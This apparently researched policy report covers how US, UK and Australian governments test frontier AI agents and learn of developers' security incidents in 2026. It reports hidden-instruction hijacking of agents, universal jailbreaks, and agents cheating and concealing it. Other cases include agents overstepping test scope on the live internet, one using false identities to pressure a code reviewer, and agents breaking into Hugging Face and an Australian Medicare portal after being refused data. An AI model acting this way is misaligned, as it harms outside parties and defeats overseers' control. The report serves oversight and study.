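The House of Representatives has passed a longer extension. Section 1706 of its annual defence bill would renew the law through 2035, add a definition of AI, and require the government to be able to share threat information in real time. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations asked congressional leaders on 1 November to keep this section. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks and utilities were among the industries behind the request.

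It may not pass in time. A vote to begin debate on the defence bill failed in the Senate in July, for reasons unrelated to information sharing. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the sharing law, has also held up a long renewal because he wants it to address free speech concerns. After the midterm elections, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the defence bill's future as uncertain and politically complicated. Another short extension seems at least as likely as a ten-year one.

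The experience of 2025 suggests that another short lapse would do limited damage. CISA planned to keep its automated system for exchanging threat information running without the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Cyber Tip-Sharing Platform to Stay Online if Law Lapses* (2025), and the effect on sharing appears to have been small, according to Computer Weekly. But companies may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to restore the protection soon, as it did. Their lawyers might be more cautious if they didn't know when a lapse would end.

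Letting the law expire would also put more at risk now than before. In the Treasury's new Gold Eagle clearinghouse, AI companies, infrastructure operators and agencies work together to find and patch software flaws. In July 2026, industry associations told House leaders that the clearinghouse depends on the law's protections. The associations were lobbying for an extension, but they attributed this point to the administration.

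The sharing law covers "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures", such as the address of an attacker's server or a way to detect an intrusion. It probably doesn't cover a developer's general account of how it confines its agents and where that confinement is weak, so it is more useful for reporting on attackers than for candid discussion of a developer's own security.

### CAISI's testing agreements

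CAISI receives the models themselves under its testing agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in August 2024, when the centre was still called the AI Safety Institute. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that the centre has since renegotiated both to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI entered agreements of their own on 5 May 2026.

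NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* sets out the main terms. CAISI may test models before and after public release and may do research with the developers. Staff from other agencies may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

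Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. A released model normally refuses to help break into a computer, so testing only that version shows how well it refuses rather than what it could do. Somebody may find a way around the refusals, or steal the model and remove them, and testing a version without safeguards shows evaluators roughly how bad that would be.

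The agreements also support testing in classified environments. Evaluators can then use secret information, for example about weaknesses in military networks or the methods of foreign hackers, without making it public. However, outsiders cannot check these tests, and the developer itself may get only part of the results.

In return for access, developers get expertise they lack. Microsoft already tests its own models, but its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, told CNN that CAISI offers additional "technical, scientific and national security expertise". Google declined to comment and xAI did not respond, according to Gold's *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said that CAISI has far fewer staff and much less computing power than the companies, and that the partnerships could give it more resources.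 This would also make CAISI depend on the companies it tests.

The legal basis for this cooperation is the agreement with each company. NIST describes the resulting product improvements as voluntary, and its announcement mentions neither a minimum testing period nor a requirement that companies fix the problems evaluators find. TechTarget's *News brief* noted in May that CAISI's testing standards and its criteria for judging a threat were still open questions.

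A model without safeguards is also more dangerous to store, whether on the developer's computers or the government's. Zero trust would be an obvious way to control who can open it, but NIST did not explain in its announcement how either side protects these versions. In March, CAISI began working with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential, which might reduce how much each side has to share.

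### The National Cyber Director's questions

The Office of the National Cyber Director coordinates cybersecurity policy at the White House. In spring 2026 it sent major technology companies questions about AI, cybersecurity, information sharing and how they might work with the government. According to TechTarget, some companies were hesitant to share sensitive information.

The office cannot compel companies to answer, and they had reasons for caution. An honest answer about how a developer protects its models would list weaknesses that a spy could use. The developer would also be disclosing them to a government that buys its products and might later regulate it. The sharing law probably would not have protected such answers unless they contained information about particular threats.

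The government could have learned a good deal about developers' own security from these questions, because it did not have to wait for an attack or a new model to ask them. TechTarget does not name the hesitant companies or explain what they withheld, so it is hard to tell whether the outreach produced much. The executive order that followed in June did include the National Cyber Director among the officials who advise on which models deserve special attention.

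### Early access under the June 2026 order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, giving agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for government access to the most capable models. The Federal Register sets out the framework's three steps.

A developer first asks the government whether a model it is developing counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides based on the model's advanced cyber capabilities. The NSA and CISA help design the tests, which the order makes classified. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, partly to make critical infrastructure more secure.

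The order's 30 days are counted back from the release to trusted partners, although many press accounts describe them as a period before public release. If a developer wants its partners to have a model on 1 October, the government's access could begin on 1 September at the earliest, and the public might have to wait until well after 1 October. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could offer just two days under the order.

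The government may share its findings with the developer "as appropriate", so a developer that hands over its model is not guaranteed to see the assessment. The order also bars reading this section as creating a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

The White House completed the framework by its 1 August deadline but has not published it. An official told The Next Web that the document is unclassified but that the government will not necessarily "broadcast" it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that they had not seen the framework's details before a meeting on 4 August. Both may be true if the final text differed from the draft.

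Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also attended the meeting, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that the companies there agreed to the arrangement. A smaller developer that wasn't invited has to decide whether to join without knowing the terms.

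It makes sense to keep the tests secret, because a developer could use a published threshold to stay just below it, and a published test could end up in a model's training data. These reasons don't apply to the rules on confidentiality, on who counts as a trusted partner, or on what the government may do with a model while it has access. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) found that even allied governments could not tell whether they would qualify for early access.

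The arrangement may also not be fully voluntary. In June the government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, which effectively took them off the market, and then worked with the company on their security before they returned. It also worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 in July, and Google gave it early access to a model for cybersecurity. The framework has no penalty for staying out, but developers may not feel free to refuse after what happened to Anthropic. That is only one case, though, and it came before the framework existed.

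The order also gave the NSA the decision about covered models. Four weeks earlier, in May, NIST had described CAISI as industry's primary government contact for testing commercial AI systems. The order did not mention CAISI by name, though it included NIST among the bodies to consult. A developer may therefore deal with two sets of government testers.

The order requires safeguards against theft and misuse while the government has access to a model, but it doesn't cover how the developer keeps its own agents within their permissions. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, told a conference that the government's work on AI security included helping developers secure their models and that CISA would take part, though the order contains no programme for this.

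### The UK and Australia

Britain divides the work similarly. The AI Security Institute tests unreleased models by agreement with their developers, and no British law requires companies to submit them. The government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI in July 2025, but these are statements of intent that a court could not enforce. In 2024, the US testers also planned to work with the institute when giving OpenAI and Anthropic feedback on safety.

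Reports about attacks go to the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Freedom of information law does not cover GCHQ, so a company can tell the NCSC about a weakness without worrying that a journalist will obtain the report using that law. The NCSC also brings in company staff part-time, so some cooperation happens between people who share an office.

In Australia, companies report incidents to the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD). Legislation from 2024 limits how the government may use information that a company volunteers, and in most cases stops regulators from using it against the company. Someone may still sue the company, and a regulator that learns of the incident in another way may still act. This protection is narrower than the American one. Microsoft has had its own arrangement with ASD for exchanging threat information since 2023. Australia is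 well behind on testing and announced an AI safety institute only in November 2025.

### Which channels deal with a developer's own security?

When developers hand over models to governments, the testing mainly measures the models' capabilities. A government may learn that a model is very good at finding software flaws, but not whether its developer lets agents share passwords. For developers' own security, the agencies rely on advice, reports made after incidents, and questions that companies can decline to answer.

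Zero trust appears by name only in the guidance channel. The six agencies' guidance of May 2026 and NIST's request for comments on agents both mention it, but the executive order and the announcements of the playbook and the testing agreements do not.

| Channel | Developer's own security | Models' capabilities | Mentions zero trust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance and NIST consultations | Yes, as advice | In part, through work on testing methods | Yes |
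| JCDC playbook | Yes, when a company reports an incident or flaw | No | Not in CISA's announcement |
| CAISI testing agreements | Indirectly, if the findings lead to improvements | Yes, the main purpose | Not in NIST's announcement |
| National Cyber Director's questions | Probably, since they covered cybersecurity | Unclear | Unknown |
| Early access under the June 2026 order | No, only protection of the model during government access | Yes, cyber capabilities | Not in the order; the framework is unpublished |
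| UK and Australian arrangements | Yes, through reports to the NCSC and ASD | Yes, through the UK's AI Security Institute | Yes, in the guidance they share with the US |

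## What has joint testing of AI agents found?

Since January 2025, government testers have shown that attackers can take over leading AI agents with hidden instructions. In July 2026, they also reported that agents exceeded their limits when no attacker was involved. Developers have fixed specific flaws that testers showed them, in one case within a day, but new attacks keep succeeding. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran most of these tests.

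### The hijacking experiments of January 2025

In January 2025 CAISI measured how easily hidden instructions could hijack an agent running on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that had best resisted such attacks. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes the experiments.

The testers used AgentDojo, a set of four simulated environments from researchers at ETH Zurich. In each trial, the agent received an ordinary task, such as one involving email or a bank account, and the material it had to read contained an instruction to do something harmful. The testers counted the trial as a hijacking if the agent carried out that instruction.

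The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. CAISI's staff and red-teamers (testers who play the attacker) from the UK institute then developed attacks against this model and tried them on tasks they had set aside for testing. The strongest new attack succeeded in 81% of cases. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so a real attacker may not need to know much about an agent's environment.

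Both measurements used the same model. The 11% measured only how well it resisted attacks already in circulation, and a serious attacker would do what the red-teamers did. A customer who compares agents by their scores on a fixed list of old attacks may therefore greatly overestimate their security.

CAISI also added harmful tasks that AgentDojo lacked: running a program from an untrusted source, sending all of a user's cloud files to a stranger, and sending deceptive emails to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent frequently complied. Across five harmful tasks, the attacks had an average success rate of 57%, but the rate varied widely by task. The agent often ran the malicious program, which could enable many other attacks, but it seldom completed a long task that involved stealing files and demanding a ransom. CAISI published its improved version of AgentDojo for others to use. It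 did not report any change to Claude as a result.

### Why a 1% success rate is not low

A model's response to the same input may vary, so CAISI tried each of the five attacks 25 times, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

A made-up example shows why repetition matters so much. Suppose a hidden instruction fools a water utility's maintenance agent in 1% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chance of the next. The agent resists a single attempt with probability 0.99. It resists 100 in a row with probability 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, which is about 0.366. The attacker therefore succeeds at least once with probability

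1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.634, or 63%.

After 69 attempts, the attacker already has an even chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer makes the model ten times as resistant, cutting the success rate per attempt from 1% to 0.1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts falls to just under 10%. But 1,000 attempts bring it back to 63%, and sending 1,000 emails costs little.

Real attempts are often not independent of one another, as CAISI's figures show. If each attack had had a 57% chance of success on every attempt, the chance of all 25 attempts failing would have been less than one in a billion, and the average success rate after 25 attempts would have been almost 100%. The actual average was 80%, so at least one of the tasks must have remained hard however often the testers tried.

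Suppose the 1% is an average over 100 different hidden instructions, one of which always works while the other 99 never do. An attacker who picks one instruction at random and sends it 100 times has only a 1% chance of succeeding, but sending each instruction once is certain to work. The average rate is the same in both cases, so readers can learn little from a single percentage unless the testers also explain how they varied the attacks.

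Attackers can learn from failed attempts, which raises their chances on later ones. Defenders can learn too, and if the utility blocks a sender after three failed attempts, the attacker in the original example has only about a 3% chance of getting through. If 100 companies use the same model and receive the same poisoned document, they may all resist it or all fall for it.

### Tests of ChatGPT Agent and of safeguards in 2025

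In July 2025, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a soon-to-be-released product that could browse websites and operate a computer for its user. CAISI had early access to learn how the system was built, and later attacked the released version.

Joint testing by OpenAI and CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in an OpenAI agent. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the flaws could in certain circumstances have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in. CAISI at first thought that OpenAI's protections made the flaws useless, but then found a way to combine them with a hijacking attack, which succeeded about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day.

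CAISI's team had expertise in both ordinary software security and language models. Software security specialists alone might have dismissed the two flaws as harmless, and language model specialists alone might never have found them.

Starting in May 2025, the UK institute worked with OpenAI to test whether users could get ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to help with biological weapons. OpenAI gave the institute access to unreleased safeguards, models with some restrictions removed, and the internal reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also stopped its system from banning the testers' accounts. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded by changing the product's configuration, correcting how it enforced its policies, and retraining some of the classifiers that detect prohibited requests.

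By the end of the most intensive period, the testers needed sophisticated methods to find a general way past the safeguards, and their attempts set off many warnings. A real attacker would probably have lost the account before succeeding, so the safeguards work partly by limiting the number of attempts.

Anthropic let US CAISI and UK AISI test several versions of the classifiers that protected models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers received documents about how the safeguards worked, the classifiers' scores as they tested, and models with all, some or none of the safeguards. They found that hidden instructions could get past early classifiers, which Anthropic then patched, and they found a "universal jailbreak", a general way of getting round a model's safety rules. Anthropic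 restructured the safeguards to deal with that whole class of attack because it decided that a patch would not be enough.

The agencies confirm these accounts only in general terms. NIST credited CAISI's research with "concrete security improvements" at both companies and referred readers to the companies' posts for details. AISI did the same. The success rate of the ChatGPT Agent attack and the speed of the repair therefore come from OpenAI, which has an interest in appearing responsive. Still, companies rarely publish how outsiders broke their products, and inventing details would have been risky because two governments could contradict them.

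The time that AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 release from DSIT, the British government department that runs AISI. Every system they tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass. Several hours of work is a serious obstacle for a casual attacker, but hardly for a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service.

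### A public competition with 250,000 attacks

About a year after its first experiments, CAISI helped analyse a much larger test. Gray Swan, an AI security company, had invited the public to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models. Some agents wrote code, some operated a computer, and others used tools. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that participants hijacked every model at least once. AISI and several frontier developers were partners in the research.

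Attacks succeeded at least once against every model, but this is less informative than it sounds because each model faced more than 19,000 attempts on average. Even a model that resisted 9,999 attempts out of 10,000 would probably have failed about twice. The differences between models matter more. Some failed far more often than others, and the most capable models were not consistently the safest, so a company can't assume that the most capable model is also the most secure.

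The researchers also found that some families of attack worked across many models and tasks, perhaps because the models share a weakness in how they follow instructions. Attacks that beat the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. This is another way in which agents' defenses are not independent, because an attacker who has found a way into the best-defended agent may also have found a way into several others.

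CAISI was to receive the competition's data for its own tests. The paper on the competition does not cover what the developers changed afterwards. In a separate evaluation, CAISI had found models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek easier to hijack than leading US models.

### Agents that break the rules unprompted

In all of these tests, someone was attacking the agent or trying to misuse it. In 2026, AISI also looked at agents that broke the rules on their own.

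Earlier results were mixed. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI developer, and found no confirmed case. But on 21 July 2026 AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it. AISI defines cheating as an action that is out of scope or explicitly prohibited and that helps the agent reach its goal. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and their written reasoning often did not mention it, so an operator who wants to catch it has to monitor the agent's actions.

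Four days later, AISI started an evaluation in which agents acted against real people.

### The 122 runs of July 2026

To compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, AISI had seven models try to break into them and find a protected piece of data. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

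| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used false identities to pressure the reviewer, who rejected the code. AISI has found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

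The agents did not break out of their sandbox, and AISI saw none of them try. AISI had deliberately given them internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block hacking. OpenAI (2026) adds that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they had to leave alone, but did not explain how they could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. This can't fully explain why agents overstepped, because others did so when they had everything they needed.

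The 9 of 43 runs should not be read as a 21% rate for Mythos 5, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent and the runs influenced each other. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left exposed. It could not have done so if the token had expired when the run that created it ended.

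AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the activity began. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. Monitoring designed for the evaluation might have caught the behaviour sooner, and AISI accepts that it did not reconsider open internet access quickly enough as models improved. It already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations and is now adding them to its cyber ranges, along with monitoring that can block an action as it happens and extra checks that each task has a permitted solution.

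The developers' first responses were mostly plans. OpenAI promised to review how it and outside testers agree on scope, internet access, credentials and stopping rules. Anthropic said it intended to assess the records of its model's behaviour. On 23 October AISI published its own analysis of why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack.

AISI cautions that the agents may at times have believed the people they contacted were part of the exercise, so it is hard to call their behaviour deliberate deception. It is still dangerous to connect an agent to the real world if it cannot tell the real world from a test.

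### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

AISI then built a simulation in which an agent could do the same sort of thing without reaching anyone. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release, again with the cyber classifiers switched off, and published the result on 28 September 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports how often each model completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, meaning an attack on software that other people use or build on:

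- GPT-6 Astra: 29.2% of runs
- GPT-5.6 Sol: 6.3%
- GPT-5.5: none

After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated targets outside that scope. GPT-5.6 Sol's lower rate of 6.3% isn't very reassuring either. If runs were independent, the chance of at least one completed attack in 20 runs would be about 73%.

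Astra often asked for permission before acting, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. So a model that asks for permission still needs a control that blocks the action until a person answers.

OpenAI's own tests suggest the opposite. In its system card, the document in which a developer reports on a new model's abilities and risks, OpenAI says that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, better at staying within its authorised scope and significantly better at resisting prompt injection. A post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, suggests that OpenAI trained away the failures it already knew about. It points out that in one test designed to catch agents breaking rules,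 the failure rate fell from 55.4% for Sol to zero for Astra, whereas in realistic work environments Astra did only two to three times better.

The post goes too far in saying that other explanations are difficult to find. The tests use different tasks, so a model may have become safer in office work while becoming more willing or able to complete an attack when its job is hacking. But the suspicion raised in the post is consistent with a limit that AISI acknowledges in its method. AISI used earlier incidents to help build its simulation, and it describes finding failures that no previous model has shown as an urgent open question.

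The main weakness of the result is that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and changed its behavior. AISI considers it possible that the model would attempt such attacks outside a simulation. OpenAI's standard safeguards are meant to block these attacks, and the 29.2% figure does not measure how often the safeguards would fail.

### Zero Energy, the hardened network

AISI's newest result, from 1 December 2026, concerns what agents can do when told to attack. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's test on The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended simulated network. AISI warned that nobody was defending the network, so the test could not show whether Mythos Preview would beat a well-defended one. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete the network.

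The new range, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive research. AISI built it with the US security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its defences, which included single sign-on, a separate computer for administrators, and protection for traffic inside the network. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI's technical report, says that the designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. The agents began without login credentials and had to gain administrative control of the research systems.

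GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. A technical fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median successful run cost $429 and took 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra, compared with $168 and 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer. It had kept the internet switched off this time.

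A setup error gave both models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The result is therefore weaker evidence that agents can break in from outside, but more relevant to zero trust, which assumes an attacker is already on the network. But Zero Energy wasn't a full test of zero trust. Its machines had automated protection, but it had no security team or AI system to respond to the intrusion. AISI had also turned off a Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation, and the network had no cloud services or real users.

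Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public model had stricter protections, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI's point is fair for ordinary users, but not for someone who steals the model.

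### What a model test cannot show about its developer

A successful attack in a test proves that a model can do something under the test's conditions, or that a safeguard has a particular hole. Repeating the test after a repair shows whether the repair stopped that attack. A failed attack proves less, because a bigger budget, better software or a more patient tester might have succeeded. Testers can also examine only what they receive. In September 2026, Anthropic did not give AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model before release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, so the institute lost the chance to find problems that Anthropic could have fixed before launch.

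None of these results shows whether a developer's own network is secure. Zero Energy belonged to a fictional company. The test of ChatGPT Agent came closest, since it found flaws in a working product, but CAISI examined what an attacker could do to a user, not how OpenAI's employees log in. Anthropic gave testers detailed documents about its classifiers, but testers would not learn from them how many employees can copy a model or how soon a departing engineer loses access.

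A developer could do very well in all the tests above and still leave its model easy to steal. The model might resist every hijacking attempt and never leave its assigned task, while the developer stores a version without safeguards on a server that 50 people can open with a shared password. A thief with the password would have no safeguards to defeat. To find the problem, a government would have to see the list of accounts and the access logs, or have its red-teamers attack the developer's network instead of its model.

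## How were governments told when developers' agents reached outside systems in 2026?

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed that agents they were training or testing had got into real organisations' systems. In one of the two best-documented cases, the victim told American law enforcement before anyone knew whose agent was responsible. In the other, OpenAI told the Australian government almost three months after the event.

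### The incidents and their dates

There is no complete public list of these cases. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 accounts from the four developers, about half of which involved an outside party. The executive's own count is over 80. OpenAI alone has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. These numbers are hard to compare because one account can cover several organisations, but the public has probably heard about only some of the cases.

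The cases with at least some dates are these:

- Google's Gemini breached three companies in May, and TechRadar reports that Google took about four months to confirm it.
- Anthropic's models breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).
- Another Anthropic model sent a made-up tip to the Philadelphia police, which went unnoticed for 72 days.
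- A Meta model breached an outside firm during a security test.
- An OpenAI model attacked a real website during a test that the security company Irregular was running, according to Willison (2026), a software developer who keeps track of such cases on his blog.
- OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki.
- OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.
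- An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal with health statistics, and a later case affected the state of New South Wales.

All dates in the table are from 2026, and a dash marks a gap.

| Developer | Affected party | Event | Developer discovered it | Affected party told | Made public | Agency involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three organisations | From April | — | — | 30 July | — |
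| Google | Three companies | May | Confirmed about four months later | — | By mid-October | — |
| OpenAI | German wiki | Spring | Before September | — | Early September, by Reuters | — |
| OpenAI | Services Australia | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, by the prime minister | Australian Signals Directorate, told by Services Australia on 15 September |
| OpenAI | Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | US law enforcement, told by Hugging Face by 16 July |
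| Anthropic | Philadelphia police | 18 July | About 28 September | — | — | The police received the tip |
| OpenAI | A real website | — | — | — | 5 August | — |
| Meta | An outside firm | — | — | — | By 8 August | — |
| OpenAI | New South Wales government | About the end of September | — | Within 48 hours | By 6 October | The state government |

The UK's AI Security Institute had its own case in July, when agents it was testing acted on the live internet. The institute is a government body and was running the agents itself, so it did not depend on a developer to tell it what had happened.

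### Who heard about Hugging Face, and when

OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems during an internal OpenAI hacking test. Hugging Face contained the attack, reported it to law enforcement and published a notice on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The agency was the FBI, according to a Reuters report cited in Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face—and Went Unnoticed for Days*.

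The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI staff to odd activity inside their own research network. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because of the break-in. OpenAI learned from this that it was responsible, according to Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day and the public a day later.

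The notice therefore came one day after the alert, but nine days after the intrusion began. In its account of the response, OpenAI names its lawyers, the security company CrowdStrike, two research groups and a software supplier, but no government agency. OpenAI may still have informed one. In early August, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their security practices, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

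OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the signals it saw could have led to an earlier response. On 27 June its monitoring picked up suspicious activity in the research network. Staff traced it to a hacking test, but the people on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July staff found that agents had gained administrator access to an internal software service. They took the service offline, changed how agents could use it, and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July. By 8 July agents were back on the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

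OpenAI did quickly notify one outside company, JFrog. On 6 July, a day after finding the damage, it reported a flaw in the JFrog software that the internal service used. Security teams have reported flaws to software makers for decades and have an established routine for doing so. They had no such routine for agents that ignored the limits of a test, and OpenAI's incident managers did not yet realise that the agents had been communicating with each other.

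Most of what is known about these early signs comes from OpenAI. It asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to review only the part of the incident from 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). The alerts of 27 June and 5 July fall outside that period.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, OpenAI asked an internal agent to research public spending on medicines. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public products. When a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, refused it some information, the agent broke in, read public and non-public files, and wrote to the server. Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), the transcript of Anthony Albanese's announcement on 24 September, describes the portal's contents as non-sensitive figures on matters such as spending. Neither OpenAI nor the government had found evidence that the agent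 saw anyone's medical records.

Nobody noticed the Medicare breach at the time. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began searching the records of old training and test runs, and its security team had written up the breach by 12 August. OpenAI did not email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament.

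At 2.42 am, OpenAI emailed an address for security tips from the public, describing a "security vulnerability" that its model had found and used, and offering a briefing. Staff saw the email during a routine check the following afternoon. They started to verify the flaw after the weekend, confirmed it on 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber centre the same day. The responsible minister heard about it at the end of that week, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese heard at the weekend.

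| Interval, in Australian time | Length |
|---|---|
| Break-in to OpenAI's internal record | At most 54 days |
| Internal record to email | At least 29 days |
| Email to first reading | Almost 36 hours |
| Email to the Signals Directorate | 5 days |
| Email to the prime minister's office | 9 days |
| Email to public announcement | 14 days |

OpenAI's delay was about 83 days, from 19 June to 10 September, Australian time. The usual figure is 84 days because it counts from 18 June, which was still the date in America when the agent broke in.

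OpenAI failed to detect the incident for up to 54 days, and it would have known sooner if it had been monitoring what the agent did during the run. It then took at least another 29 days to email Australia, even though its security team already had the case on file. Better monitoring would not have shortened this second delay, but OpenAI could have avoided it by sending the email on the day it recorded the case. The exact length of each delay is uncertain because 12 August is only the latest date by which OpenAI had recorded the incident.

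Organisations typically keep their logs for 90 days, according to TechRadar, so evidence can be deleted in the meantime. If Services Australia did the same, it confirmed the flaw on day 88, two days before it would have started deleting records of the break-in. With the same limit, the three companies that Gemini breached would have started deleting theirs well before four months had passed.

### OpenAI's explanation, and why Australia rejected it

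OpenAI said it spent the time between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Albanese objected to both the delay and the use of a public mailbox.

OpenAI would have learned what its agent had done to the government server more quickly by asking Services Australia. OpenAI's own records showed only what the agent had sent and received, and Services Australia held the server logs that could show what the agent had changed. A company should check its facts before it tells a foreign government that its agent has broken into a government server, but the flaw stayed open while OpenAI investigated, and anyone else who found it could have used it.

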